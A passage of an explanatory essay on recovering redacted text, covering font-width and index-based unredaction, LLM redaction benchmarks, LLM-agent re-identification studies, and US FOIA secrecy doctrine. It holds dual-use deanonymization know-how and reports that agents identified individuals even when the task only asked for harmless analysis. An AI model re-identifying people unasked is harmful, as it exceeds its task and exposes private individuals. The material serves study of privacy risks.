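Calibri is the worst at hiding names because its letters vary more in width. In Courier, the number of letters revealed only 2.7 bits. Much of the success also comes from knowing how common each surname is. When Bland and colleagues made every surname equally likely, the chance of a correct guess from Times New Roman with Word's adjustments fell from 59% to 11%.

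Turning the page into an image before blacking out a name only partly protects it. In a test with ten lines from court documents and about 235,000 possible names, exact measurement distinguished 2,017 different widths, or about 11 bits of information. At the resolution of an ordinary 300-dot-per-inch scan, it distinguished 252, or about 8 bits. The 2023 version of *Story Beyond the Eye* explains that the attack on text positions works on pages that were scanned, converted to searchable text and then redacted, but not on pages redacted before scanning. Putting a substitute name into the original document before making the PDF avoids the problem altogether.

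### From simulations to real files

Names were harder to recover from real documents. Bland and colleagues looked at files that US agencies had released under the Freedom of Information Act and at reports by inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside government. They found 769 redacted names on lines that matched Word's pattern exactly, and tested them against a list of about 7 million first names, surnames and combinations with initials. Only three redactions had a single match. Redactions with at least one match typically had 494 in the Freedom of Information files and 1,081 in the inspectors' reports.

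They did better with a small set of historical national security documents, where the hidden words were acronyms, countries and nationalities. Five of nine redactions had a unique match. There are only a few hundred countries and nationalities, so the same measurement leaves far fewer candidates. A redaction that hides the name of a member of Congress is weak for the same reason.

Such results are usually hard to check because nobody outside the agency knows what the bar covers. Bland and colleagues got around this by using the court filings in which the text was still under the bar. They deleted the names and ran their program on what was left. Whenever the right name was in the dictionary, the program's list of matches included it. In two cases where the name was the only redaction on its line, the lists had 24 and 210 names, and the right ones were the 14th and 127th most common, so guessing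 the most common name would have been wrong both times.

False matches are a more serious problem. Judging by the court filings, Bland and colleagues expected about 72% of redacted names to produce no match because their dictionary did not cover the form of the name, such as a first name followed by a surname. Only 55% of the 769 redactions produced no match, so they estimate that about 17% returned a list of names that lacked the right one. That would be roughly 130 of the 348 lists, or more than a third. The estimate is rough because it applies a proportion from court filings to other kinds of document. The web searches they used to check some results also found no false matches. They advise treating the method as a way to rule names out.

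The company with 2,000 employees shows why a short list can mislead. About one name in 50 fits the width of the redaction and one in 20 fits the warehouse clue, so about one in 1,000 fits both by chance. If the hidden name belongs to an outside contractor who isn't on the employee list, about two employees will still fit. The chance of finding exactly two names is about 27% whether or not the right name is on the list, so finding two is no evidence that the reader started with the right list. Someone who was 80% sure of the list beforehand should give each of the two names a probability of 40%.

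### An index and a second copy

A redacted word that can't be guessed from its own sentence can sometimes be recovered from other pages of the document. Ghislaine Maxwell, an associate of Epstein who was later convicted of sex trafficking, testified in a defamation suit in 2016. A court released the transcript in October 2020, after lawyers had spent days arguing over the redactions. It included an alphabetical index of its words, with the pages where each appeared. The censors blacked out the sensitive words in the index too, but left them in alphabetical order with their page numbers visible.

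Above the Law's *Problems With Redactions* (2020) describes how three journalists at Slate used this. One blacked-out entry came between "clients" and "clock", which suggested "Clinton". The censors had missed one occurrence of the word, on page 135, and it was indeed "Clinton". Two more entries, one between "airport" and "alcohol" and one between "depth" and "describe", appeared next to each other on the same four pages. Slate concluded that they were "Alan" and "Dershowitz". For Prince Andrew, the journalists had help from a law firm's unredacted address on North Andrews Avenue. (A mention in the transcript is not evidence that someone did anything wrong.)

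The position of each blank in the alphabetical index restricted its first few letters, because the hidden entry had to fall between the visible entries above and below it. The width of the bars was not used. Once a reader has worked out an entry, they also know the hidden word on every page it lists. *Another Lesson About Redaction*, from Lowering the Bar, points out that redacting such a document may therefore mean redacting much of the index as well. Schneier (2020), in *Reverse-Engineering the Redactions in the Ghislaine Maxwell Deposition*, at first thought the technique was new, then added that scholars had used a similar one in 1991 to recover the Dead Sea Scrolls.

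The visible "Clinton" confirmed one of Slate's answers. Most of the others rest on how well they fit the alphabetical order, the page numbers and the surrounding testimony. Miami Herald's *More Maxwell documents are released* covers a further release in December 2022, in which the court unsealed several names. These came from a different session of Maxwell's testimony, so they can't settle whether Slate's other answers were right. The court had learned from the episode by then, and the indexes in later releases were blacked out.

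The Herald's reporters also compared the new transcript with earlier releases of it and found the word "children" newly blacked out in two places. Anyone with both copies could read the covered word and see that the censor's standards had changed, which they could not have learned from either copy alone.

Something similar may be possible with the Epstein files. Fortune reports that the Justice Department first released a 119-page document marked "Grand Jury-NY" with every page blacked out, and soon posted updated versions of some grand jury records. Blacking out every page hides the content about as well as redaction can, but it doesn't hide the document's existence, subject or length. Wherever a later version shows more text, a reader can see what the first censor covered.

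### What language models add

Width and letter positions can only test guesses. A language model is a convenient source of guesses because its training text contains a lot of information about who tends to appear in which kind of document. In Bayes' rule, the model supplies the prior odds for each name and the measurement supplies the likelihood ratio.

Schneier (2024), in *Using LLMs to Unredact Text*, pointed to early attempts to do this. Maxwell Bland commented below the post that his group had tried it as well. He said the model had worked like an automated web search, and in a number of cases it had helped the group find outside confirmation of a name. Bland worried about confirmation bias, because someone who already suspects a certain person can easily write a prompt that leads the model to the same suspicion, and then count the model's answer as independent evidence.

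Language models are also good at filling gaps with text that merely sounds right. In *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs*, Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026) removed one to three sentences at a time from news articles, stories and encyclopedia entries, and asked 20 open models to fill the 9,142 resulting gaps. Another model graded the results for qualities such as fluency and consistency with the surrounding text. One of the smallest models, Gemma-2-2B, got the highest grade, 4.02 out of 5, while the much larger Llama-3.3-70B got at most 3.71. But the larger model did better on automatic measures of how closely the wording matched the original. A reader who chooses the most convincing reconstruction of a redacted passage may therefore choose a less accurate one.

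*Towards Quantifying The Privacy Of Redacted Text* (Gusain and Leith, 2023) uses this ability to invent text to test how well a redaction works. A model writes many complete versions of a redacted text, all consistent with the visible words, and the method estimates how many there are and how much they differ. The more similar the versions are in meaning, the more the context reveals about what is missing, even if the redacted words are fully covered.

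The results of such tests depend on which model does the guessing. In *Domain Agnostic Text Redaction from Natural Language Rules Using Instruction Tuning*, Arunagiri, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested their own company's redaction system by estimating how likely someone was to reconstruct the hidden content. They report high reconstruction error, which is a good sign, but a stronger model, or one that can search the web, might still succeed.

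### How well models redact

Models increasingly do the redacting too, and two benchmarks published in 2026 measure how well they do it. For *RedacBench*, Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026) collected 514 texts, mostly emails from the energy company Enron and from Hillary Clinton's time as US secretary of state. They wrote 187 confidentiality policies, such as keeping instructors' names private, and broke the texts down into 8,053 propositions, each a small fact that a reader could draw from the text. Some are only implied. For instance, a reader might infer that a writer who attended a meeting at a company works there.

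Each model redacted the texts according to the policies. GPT-4.1-mini then judged which propositions a reader could still infer from the redacted texts. The security score is the share of sensitive propositions that could no longer be inferred, and the utility score is the share of harmless ones that still could.

When the models only removed sensitive words and phrases, security was between 36% and 52%, depending on the model, and utility was between 73% and 85%. Around half or more of the sensitive facts could still be inferred. Rewriting the whole text hid more of the sensitive facts but lost many more of the harmless ones. GPT-5 reached 72% security with 49% utility. GPT-5-mini reached the highest security, 81%, after two rounds of rewriting, but kept only 38% of the harmless facts.

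These RedacBench scores don't distinguish sensitive facts stated in sentences the model missed from those a reader can infer from the text around the gap. The judge also had an easier task than someone trying to uncover a secret, because it was given each proposition and only had to say whether the text supported it, while a real reader would have to think of the right proposition first. The judge was fairly reliable, missing 1.45% of the true propositions when it read the original texts.

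*RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested only the choice of what to redact. Its 200 documents were labelled by hand, with some items marked as mandatory to redact, such as passwords, and others as contextual, because their sensitivity depends on who is reading and why. A model's R-Score rises with the share of mandatory items it covers, and falls if it covers harmless text or only part of a contextual item. A perfect score is 1. The strongest general-purpose models, equipped with software tools, averaged 0.71 over all 200 documents, and the best small specialised models averaged 0.58. On 48 documents that human volunteers had also redacted, the strong models scored 0.81 and the volunteers 0.77.

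Nobody in that study tried to recover the hidden text, so a high R-Score doesn't mean a redaction is hard to undo. The 85 volunteers agreed with the benchmark's labels on 89.4% of the mandatory items but only 47.7% of the contextual ones. When several people share the work of redacting a large file, one of them can therefore easily leave visible a detail that another has covered.

### Identifying people from the text that remains

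A censor can remove every name from a document without leaving a mark and still fail to hide who it is about. Re-identification means linking a record stripped of names to a particular person, usually by combining details that are harmless on their own. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that ZIP code, birth date and gender are enough to uniquely identify 87% of the US population.

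Counting in bits makes this less surprising. Picking one person out of 340 million takes about 28 bits. A full birth date gives about 15, gender one more, and a ZIP code another 15 or so, assuming people are spread evenly over some 30,000 inhabited ZIP codes. The total is about 31 bits, which is more than enough. Real people are not spread evenly, which is one reason the figure is 87% and not higher.

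In 2008, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that a handful of film ratings could identify people in a supposedly anonymous data set published by Netflix. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated the exercise with agents, which are language models that can run code or search the web on their own. They took 1,000 users from the Netflix data, gave the agent two to eight of one user's ratings with some of the stars and dates altered, and asked it to find that user.

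Given only two ratings, GPT-5 found the right user 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the classical matching method. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of language models. The classical method reached 60.2% with a more generous tolerance for wrong dates, while Claude 4.5 reached only 53.3%, and its results varied a lot between samples of users. With eight ratings, every method scored at least 97%. The pool was also small compared with the original release, which covered about 480,000 subscribers. Identifying one person in that release takes 19 bits of information, compared with 10 in the pool tested. Matching users clearly took less effort than in 2008, because the agents worked from general instructions in plain English and nobody had to design a matching formula for them.

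Besides the Netflix test, the study by Ko and colleagues included InferLink, a benchmark of constructed pairs of anonymous and named records, each with exactly one correct match. Claude 4.5 identified the right person in 16 of 20 cases even though the task was framed as harmless analysis and didn't ask for anyone's identity. When the task did ask for an identity, GPT-5 succeeded in 19 of 20. Instructing the agents to respect privacy could suppress this behaviour but also made them worse at the task.

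Ko and colleagues also used the search histories that AOL published in 2006 with users' names removed. They discarded histories in which people had searched for themselves, and chose 40 that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests. An agent with web access proposed identities, and the researchers corroborated 10 of them from public sources. This is not a 25% success rate, because the researchers had picked histories rich in clues and nobody knows how many of the 40 people could have been found.

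### Interviews and online profiles

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, with some details redacted. Of these, 125 were with scientists. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, found 24 interviews in which a scientist discussed published work, and had a model with web access look for the publications. The model linked six of the 24 to specific works. Some were theses, which identify the scientist because they have a single author. A paper with several authors only narrows the possibilities to those people. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

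Li does not mention the redaction marks helping to identify the work. The scientists had described their methods, findings and collaborators in enough detail for a search to find it, and in some cases finding it revealed what Anthropic had redacted. Anthropic told Li that the participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published, and that it regarded the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

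Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on 33 of the scientists' interviews. It named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the answers to be right. In the other two cases, the transcript contradicted the person's academic profile. The researchers had no list of participants to check against, and they acknowledge that nobody can fully verify the accuracy of either study.

To get results they could verify, researchers chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had publicly linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They used a model to remove the users' names, links and account handles, but left in their employers, interests and the names of people they knew. An agent with web search then correctly identified 226 of the 338, or 67%. It gave 25 wrong answers and declined to answer in nearly all the other cases, so 90% of its answers were right.

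The right answers are known because these users linked to their LinkedIn pages, which also makes the sample unrepresentative. Someone who does that isn't trying to be anonymous, and has probably been careless with other details too. Lermen and colleagues accept that the 67% may be too high for ordinary users. They expect the rate of wrong answers to carry over better, because an agent that can abstain when the evidence is weak shouldn't guess more often on a harder profile. Even if that rate carries over, the answers would be less trustworthy. If the agent identified only 34 of 338 more cautious users and still named the wrong person 25 times, only 58% of its answers would be right.

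Re-identification also depends heavily on how much people have written about themselves. In a larger experiment, Lermen and colleagues had models summarise each profile, search for similar ones and compare the best candidates. With the threshold set so that 99% of answers were right, this linked 45.1% of Hacker News accounts to the correct LinkedIn profile, while an adaptation of the classical method linked 0.1%. At the same threshold, the same approach matched only 2.8% of users across film discussion groups on Reddit.

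In Li's study, the model gave its highest confidence rating to seven interviews, but Li rejected one as a false match after reading the transcript and the papers. The project that the scientist described was probably still under review, and the model had found earlier work by a largely overlapping group of authors. Once the new paper is published, that interview may become identifiable too, even if the transcript stays the same.

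## How secrecy law handles inference from fragments and from refusals

Governments have the same difficulty with the documents they release, because they can't take them back or foresee what readers will later compare them with. American courts have ruled on this problem since the 1970s, mostly in lawsuits where the government was hiding information from campaigners, journalists or former employees. Judges have had to decide whether an agency may withhold something that is harmless on its own because of what a reader could combine it with. They have also had to decide what an agency may say when refusing to answer would itself give the secret away.

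Under the main statute, the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone may ask a federal agency for records, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. If it refuses, the requester can sue. The agency must then justify the refusal, usually in a sworn statement. The judge decides the matter afresh and may read the documents in private. Exemption 1 covers information properly classified under a presidential order in the interest of national defence or foreign policy. Exemption 7 covers some law enforcement information.

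### Harmless pieces of a secret picture

The mosaic argument is the claim that the government must withhold individually harmless fragments because together they would reveal a secret. Suppose one document lists the dates an FBI agent met an informant inside a company, and another lists the days each employee was away from work. Neither identifies the informant, but the two together might. If the first document is already public, the FBI has a good reason to withhold the second, even if it looks unimportant.

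Lawyers often trace the argument to a case about a former employee's writing rather than a FOIA request. *The Marchetti Case, New Case Law*, published by the CIA, recounts how the agency went to court to stop a magazine article that Victor Marchetti was planning after he left the CIA. The agency relied on the secrecy agreement he had signed when he joined. Marchetti argued that the First Amendment protected him from any restraint before publication. In *United States of America v. Victor L. Marchetti* (1972), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, enforced the agreement only for classified information, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

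The opinion is remembered for a short passage in which the appeals court wrote that the significance of one item may depend on knowing many others, so something trivial to an uninformed person may matter a great deal to someone with a broad view. The court added that judges are badly placed to acquire that view in intelligence matters. This second point has had at least as much effect as the first, because it gives judges a reason to accept the government's word about which fragments are dangerous.

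In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), the D.C. Circuit quoted that passage and compared intelligence gathering to building a mosaic. Twenty-seven people and organisations that had opposed the Vietnam War had sued over two operations of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. From 1967 to 1973, MINARET searched intercepted foreign signals for names on watchlists, which over time included about 1,200 Americans. SHAMROCK processed telegrams entering or leaving the United States. The plaintiffs wanted the NSA to say whether it had acquired their messages. The government invoked the state secrets privilege, which allows it to keep military and diplomatic secrets out of lawsuits.

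The plaintiffs argued that a bare yes or no would reveal nothing about methods. The appeals court called this naive. Each plaintiff knew which communication channels they had used, and so did whoever had written to them. A foreign government that had written to several of them could compare the answers and work out which channels the NSA was monitoring.

An invented example shows how quickly this evidence adds up. Suppose the NSA catches 80% of the messages to people on its watchlist when it monitors a circuit, and an embassy has used one circuit to send a message to each of four such people. The NSA is certain to have no message for the first person if the circuit is unmonitored, and has a 20% chance of having none if it is monitored. If it says it has none, the likelihood ratio is therefore 5 in favor of the circuit being unmonitored. If it says the same for all four, and its misses are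 independent, the ratio is 5⁴, or 625. Four such answers would make the embassy nearly certain that the circuit was safe, although one alone would be weak evidence.

The trial judge had accepted the government's secrecy claim about MINARET but ordered it to answer about SHAMROCK, because so much about it was already public. The appeals court allowed the government to stay silent about both. It required only a "reasonable danger" that an answer would expose military matters, and said courts owe such secrecy claims the "utmost deference". The plaintiffs could not prove that the NSA had intercepted their messages, so their claims failed.

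The Supreme Court applied this reasoning in CIA v. Sims (1985), a FOIA case. The requesters wanted the names of the people and institutions that had done research for MKULTRA, a CIA programme on controlling human behaviour. The Court ruled that the researchers were intelligence sources, whom the agency's director had a legal duty to protect. It also let the CIA withhold the names of institutions, because someone who knew the programme could often deduce the researcher from the institution. A university, for example, might employ only a handful of people who could have done the work.

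In 2003, the D.C. Circuit accepted a broader claim in a case brought by the Center for National Security Studies. It allowed the Justice Department to withhold the names of people detained during the investigation of the 11 September 2001 attacks. The government feared that terrorist groups could use a full list to work out where investigators were looking and where they weren't. The court did not require the department to show that releasing each name by itself would do harm.

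### Classifying a collection

The mosaic argument usually concerns documents that a reader might combine with material from elsewhere. A related rule covers collections the government itself holds. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, lets officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if together they reveal an additional association or relationship that meets the ordinary standards for classification and that the separate items do not already reveal.

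Under those ordinary standards, an authorised official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. The Department of Justice's guide to Exemption 1, which mainly covers the law up to November 2022, notes that the Trump and Biden administrations both kept the order. Presidents have issued and replaced such orders since 1951, so this rule is easier to change than FOIA.

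The guide describes a 2017 case in which the government refused to release printouts from Westlaw, a commercial database of court decisions and other legal material. Anyone with a subscription could read the same pages, but a judge accepted the government's explanation that releasing the printouts could reveal national security information that was not evident from the documents in isolation. Even if a court decision is public, the fact that government lawyers chose to print it is evidence of the legal question they were working on.

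### When refusing is an answer

A person might ask the FBI whether a neighbour is an informant. If the bureau replies that its informant files on the neighbour are exempt from disclosure, it answers the question, because it confirms that the files exist even though it withholds their contents.

In Phillippi v. CIA (1976), the D.C. Circuit accepted that an agency may refuse to say whether it has requested records. The journalist Harriet Phillippi had asked for records of the CIA's efforts to discourage reporting about the Hughes Glomar Explorer, a ship the agency had used to recover part of a sunken Soviet submarine. The CIA would neither confirm nor deny that it had such records, which lawyers now call a Glomar response. The court required the agency to explain in public, in as much detail as it could, why it couldn't answer, and required that the requester be able to challenge the explanation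 before the judge considered secret evidence. It repeated this condition in Halkin.

A Glomar response hides whether records exist only if the agency also gives it when there are none. Suppose the FBI gets 1,000 requests, each about a different person, and 20 of those people are informants. If it gives a Glomar response for the 20 and says "no records" for the other 980, the responses identify every informant. If it also gives a Glomar response for a randomly chosen 10% of the 980, there are 118 such responses, and 17% of them are about informants, compared with 2% of all the people asked about. The other 882 people are ruled out, which also helps someone looking for an informant. A requester learns nothing only if all 1,000 requests get the same response, which leaves each person's chance of being an informant at 2%.

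Requesters can test whether an agency is consistent. Someone who suspects a neighbour of being an informant could send the same request about ten people who are certainly not. If the agency answers "no records" for those ten but gives a Glomar response for the neighbour, neither confirming nor denying that records exist, the difference suggests that the neighbour is an informant. The agency therefore has to base its response on the kind of request, regardless of what its files contain.

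In *Shapiro et al v. Department of Justice* (2016), Judge Randolph Moss of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explained that an agency may give a Glomar response even if it has no records, provided that an exemption would protect the fact of their existence. When an agency uses the response properly, it holds either a protected record or nothing, so the requester loses no document that FOIA entitles them to see. The only disadvantage for honest requesters is that those who would have been told "no records" don't get that answer.

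Judges can also decline to treat a refusal as evidence. In *Salisbury v. United States*, a case about alleged NSA interception, the trial court would not presume that the agency had intercepted the plaintiff's messages merely because the government insisted on its privilege. That rule binds only the court. A foreign intelligence service reading about the case can infer whatever the evidence supports, so the agency still needs to refuse consistently.

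### Answering as if the records did not exist

In 1986 Congress gave law enforcement agencies another option, which is to "treat the records as not subject to the requirements of" FOIA in three narrow cases. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California reproduces these provisions, called exclusions, in full in *Islamic Shura Council v. Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2011). The first covers records of a criminal investigation whose subject doesn't know about it, if revealing that the records exist could interfere with enforcement. The second covers an informant's records when a third party requests them by the informant's name, unless the informant's status has been officially confirmed. The third covers FBI records on foreign intelligence, counterintelligence or international terrorism when their existence is classified.

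In practice, when the FBI uses an exclusion, it tells the requester that it found no records. Unlike a Glomar response, this doesn't require the bureau to refuse everyone else who asks a similar question, because the rare false answer is hidden among many true ones. Moss cited the department's figures from a 2015 report, which show 145 uses of an exclusion in a year, or 0.23% of more than 60,000 requests. If 30,000 of those requests had turned up nothing, and all 145 exclusions had produced the same answer, about one "no records" answer in 200 would have been false. Most people would have little reason to doubt theirs. Someone who had just committed a serious crime should be more suspicious, because exclusions are not spread evenly across requesters.

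The possible answers differ in what they hide:

| Answer | Content | Existence of records | Fact of withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We have records, but they are exempt" | Hidden | Revealed | Revealed |
| Glomar response | Hidden | Hidden, if the agency also gives it when it has no records | Hidden on the same condition, though the refusal to answer is obvious |
| "No records", under an exclusion | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden, unless another document contradicts the answer |

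The last of those conditions turned out to matter, because the FBI routinely creates a document that can contradict its answer.

### The FBI's records of its own searches

When the FBI receives a request for records, an analyst looks for relevant files and fills in a search slip, which usually lists the files searched and the dates. The analyst may also write processing notes, for example to explain why a file could not be released. The slips and notes are themselves government records, so anyone can request them. Ryan Shapiro (a doctoral student at MIT, according to Lawfare), the journalist Jeff Stein, the news organisation Truthout and the non-profit National Security Counselors asked for the paperwork behind dozens of earlier requests, some their own and some made by other people.

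A search slip may mention a file that the FBI has told the requester doesn't exist. The bureau can't plausibly deny having a slip, because it makes one for every request. Releasing the slip would reveal the file, and blacking out the file's entry would show that the search had found something. Withholding the whole slip would show the same thing, because a slip from a search that found nothing would contain nothing to protect.

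The FBI illustrated this with 50 earlier requests, 49 of them ordinary and one concerning a secret investigation. If it released the search slips for the 49 and refused the fiftieth, the refusal would point to the investigation. To avoid this, it chose to refuse all 50, adopting a policy of withholding every search slip and processing note from the last 25 years that related to a request for investigative files.

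This policy would have concealed the exclusions, because a refusal that the FBI gives in every case has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence of an exclusion. Moss accepted that the problem was serious and that a sophisticated requester might draw the inference the FBI feared. But in January 2016 he ruled that FOIA did not permit the policy.

The FBI had relied on Exemption 7(E), which protects law enforcement techniques. Moss pointed out that analysts write search slips to answer FOIA requests, and that the FBI had not shown that every slip as a whole was a law enforcement record. He added that the use of exclusions was not a secret technique, since the statute describes it. He also rejected the comparison with a Glomar response. The FBI admitted that the great majority of its slips were not exempt, and wanted to withhold them only to "amass a haystack" around the few that were. At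 the department's overall rate of exclusions, the FBI would be withholding the slips from roughly 430 requests for each request that involved an exclusion.

The difference is that an agency giving a Glomar response when it has no records uses empty searches as cover, so nobody loses a document, whereas the FBI wanted to use real documents that the public had a right to read. The same objection applies to the censor of 1,000 records who redacts harmless ones at random, if readers have a legal right to those records.

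Moss also thought the mosaic argument did not help the FBI. That argument justifies withholding a fragment because the fragment itself would help reveal something dangerous when combined with others. The FBI wanted to withhold its 49 harmless slips so that the fiftieth would not stand out, and it did not claim that the 49 would reveal anything in combination.

### A smaller haystack

The FBI had already narrowed its policy when Moss asked its lawyer at a hearing whether narrower approaches were possible. The lawyer said he didn't know, and the FBI didn't tell the court about the change until almost ten months after making it. Under the newer policy, the FBI withheld processing records only if the original request had led to a "no records" or Glomar response.

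This protects excluded files nearly as well while withholding fewer slips. When a "no records" answer hides an excluded file, the FBI needs to withhold only the slips from requests that got the same answer, because the requester can already tell the other requests apart. Releasing the slip from a request that produced 500 pages of documents, for example, does not expose the file. A request that produced some documents may also involve an excluded file, but a redaction on its slip has other possible explanations, since slips also list files that the FBI withholds openly.

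Because it was so late in the case, Moss did not let the FBI defend even this policy in general terms and required an argument about the particular records. *Shapiro et al v. Department of Justice* (2017), decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, therefore concerned only Shapiro's own 58 requests, of which 42 had received a "no records" answer. The FBI wanted to withhold the slips and notes for all 42, and this time it won.

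Moss illustrated his reasoning with an imaginary request about whether John Adams, the future president, was an informant in the Continental Congress. A slip showing an exclusion would suggest that he was, and one showing a truly empty search would suggest that he wasn't. Both could be law enforcement information because both would reveal something about the FBI's list of informants. Moss wrote that the absence of a record can reflect information just as much as its existence does. This answered one of his objections from 2016, when the FBI had treated the slips from empty searches as harmless cover. The FBI could now argue that those slips needed protection themselves.

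Moss also accepted a mosaic argument. Shapiro had asked about many related people, groups and incidents connected with what the FBI called animal rights extremism. Eleven of the 58 requests were also part of another lawsuit over 81 requests on domestic terrorism, and he had filed 260 more on the same general subject. The FBI argued that, given all these requests, the slips could show which activists it was investigating and which it had overlooked. It did not claim that any one slip would reveal its methods, or even that all the slips would do so without other information. Relying partly on a sworn statement that Shapiro's side was not allowed to read, Moss found that the bureau had met its "modest burden" of explaining the risk logically.

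If one of the 42 answers did conceal an exclusion, a requester who knew that would still have only a 1 in 42 chance of picking it at random. The protection is incomplete, because some of the 42 subjects are presumably likelier targets. Moss said that the risk depended on what was already public, so it would be the same whoever asked for the slips. Shapiro's persistence had therefore made these records harder for everyone to get.

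The same ruling shows that a mosaic claim can fail for lack of detail. The FBI also wanted to withhold file numbers on 122 pages. According to the plaintiffs, in the number 91B-BA-124576, 91 stands for bank robbery and similar crimes, B for burglary or larceny of $10,000 and over, and BA for the Baltimore office, and the final digits are a case number. The FBI argued that criminals could use many such numbers to make a "heat map" of what it investigated and where. Moss agreed that this was possible in theory, but he could not tell whether the investigations were still open or had closed decades earlier, so he left the matter undecided.

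### Keeping a secret from the judge

The FBI's processing records could contradict its answers, and in another case the court's own proceedings created that risk. In May 2006, six organisations and five individuals in Southern California, most of them Muslim groups and their leaders, asked the FBI for any records of its surveillance of them. A year later, the FBI told nine of them that it had found no records. It gave the other two, the Council on American-Islamic Relations in California and Hussam Ayloush, a total of four partly redacted pages.

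After they sued, the FBI searched again for the other nine and produced about 120 pages, with large parts blacked out as "outside the scope" of the request. The plaintiffs found this hard to believe because they had asked for anything that related or referred to them, and such a broad request should have left little irrelevant material in documents that mentioned them. They had inferred correctly from the unusual breadth of their request and the unusual amount of redaction.

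The government told the court that it had released everything responsive. When Judge Cormac Carney ordered it to hand over the unredacted documents for private review, it acknowledged that the redacted passages were responsive and that it had not disclosed the existence of many other documents. It argued that FOIA entitled it to give the judge the same misleading account it had given the plaintiffs, because the truth would compromise national security. Carney replied that the government "cannot, under any circumstance, affirmatively mislead the Court".

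In *Islamic Shura Council of S. Cal. v. F.B.I.* (2011), the Ninth Circuit agreed on that point. An agency that can't safely explain itself in a public statement has to ask for private review, and it may not tell the judge that it has produced everything when it hasn't. But the appeals court found that Carney's sealed order, which he had intended to publish, contained information that should stay secret, and sent the order back for revision.

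A judge who knows the secret still has to write a public order. The first order by Carney, of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, repeated the FBI's false page counts as fact in 2009. His revised order, in April 2011, kept the contents of the documents secret but said that the government had found a significant number of additional ones. This disclosed that the FBI held more records on at least some of the plaintiffs, which is the kind of fact that an exclusion is meant to hide. If the government had asked for private review at the start, it might have avoided a public ruling about its honesty.

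The plaintiffs did not get the documents, because Carney found that they were not entitled to any further information about the searches. In November 2011, according to the Department of Justice's *Court Decisions*, he ordered the government to pay the legal fees for their motion to have it penalised. The Ninth Circuit reversed that order in March 2014, in *Islamic Shura Council of Southern California v. Federal Bureau of Investigation*, because the plaintiffs had filed the motion about five months after his April ruling decided the dispute. The court recognised that they could not have acted before the FBI's deception came to light, since the proceedings were closed to them, but held that the motion was still too late.

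### Whether anyone can test a mosaic claim

Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, calls it uncontroversial that fragments can reveal a secret in combination. The controversy begins when the government uses this idea, known as the mosaic theory, as a reason to withhold records, silence someone or collect private information. The law professor David Pozen made the best-known criticism in a 2005 Yale Law Journal article. In the abstract, reproduced in FreeGovInfo's *New paper on “The Mosaic Theory”*, he accepts the theory as "essentially valid" but objects that agencies have applied it in unfalsifiable ways. He found that agencies had used it more aggressively after September 2001, and urged judges to examine such claims more closely.

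The claim is hard to falsify because the agency describes neither the secret picture nor the other pieces, and may be unable to do so without disclosing them. The judge sees only one harmless document and the agency's assurance that it matters. Later events seldom help, because a lack of visible harm is consistent with the claim whether the agency withholds the document or releases it, since an adversary may learn something from a release without anyone noticing. Moss observed in 2017 that almost anything a law enforcement agency does could be a tiny piece of some enormous mosaic.

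A D.C. Circuit judge raised a similar objection soon after Halkin, writing in *On Petition for Rehearing En Banc* that the panel had deferred to the government without assessing the claim afresh or weighing the interest in disclosure. The court declined to rehear the case.

The government's best reply is that courts should defer because, if the danger lies in the combination, only someone who knows the other pieces can see it, and that is usually the agency. Courts have also held that predictions of harm to national security are always partly speculative, so demanding proof of actual harm would go too far. The Department of Justice's guide cites a 2021 decision in which the D.C. Circuit refused to require the CIA, when defending a Glomar response, to show that disclosure would do harm in every plausible circumstance.

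In 1982 the FBI's director, William Webster, published an article about Operation Mosaic, an experiment with which the bureau had tried to support the factual claim. He wrote that requesters could combine seemingly innocuous releases with other releases, or with what they already knew, to uncover sensitive sources and investigations. He thought the effect was perhaps greatest in the bureau's work on organised crime and foreign counterintelligence.

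Shapiro sought the records of that test in a separate lawsuit from the one about search slips. This time the FBI had given him a slip, which listed 28 files as responsive or potentially responsive to one of his searches. The bureau later said that all of them were either irrelevant to his request or destroyed. In December 2019 the D.C. Circuit found this explanation inadequate in *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice*. The FBI had not said why files it first marked as responsive had turned out to be irrelevant, or how it knew that others had been destroyed. For the files whose numbers it had redacted, it had not said which reason applied.

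A different search, for "Operation Mosaic", had found three files that the FBI dismissed as containing counterintelligence and organised crime information. Those were the fields Webster had singled out, so the court wanted a better explanation for those files too. It sent the case back without deciding whether Shapiro should get the files. The slip had let him compare the bureau's final answer with what its analyst had first found, which was what the FBI feared in the other lawsuit.

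The government won in Marchetti, Halkin and Sims, in the detainee case of 2003, and on the Westlaw printouts and Shapiro's 42 requests in 2017. Its clearest defeat among these cases came in 2016, when it tried to withhold records without claiming they were pieces of a mosaic. These prominent rulings are not a random sample, so they don't show how often the government wins, but they fit Pozen's complaint that judges rarely reject a mosaic claim that an agency has plausibly explained. The undecided dispute over file numbers suggests that judges can at least ask for specifics, such as whether an investigation is still open.

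AI agents that can identify people from scattered details make the government's factual premise more plausible, but they could also help test particular claims. An agency could give an agent all the public information on a subject, ask it to work out the secret, and then repeat the test with the disputed document included. If the agent succeeded only with the document, a judge reviewing the results in private would have much better evidence than a general assurance. If it failed even with the document, the result would be less conclusive, because a foreign intelligence service may hold information that was never public.

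## Whether language models notice what is missing

The journalists who worked on the Maxwell transcript knew words were missing and looked for them. A language model usually reads a file for another reason, such as summarising it or answering a question, and may pass over a gap without using it as evidence.

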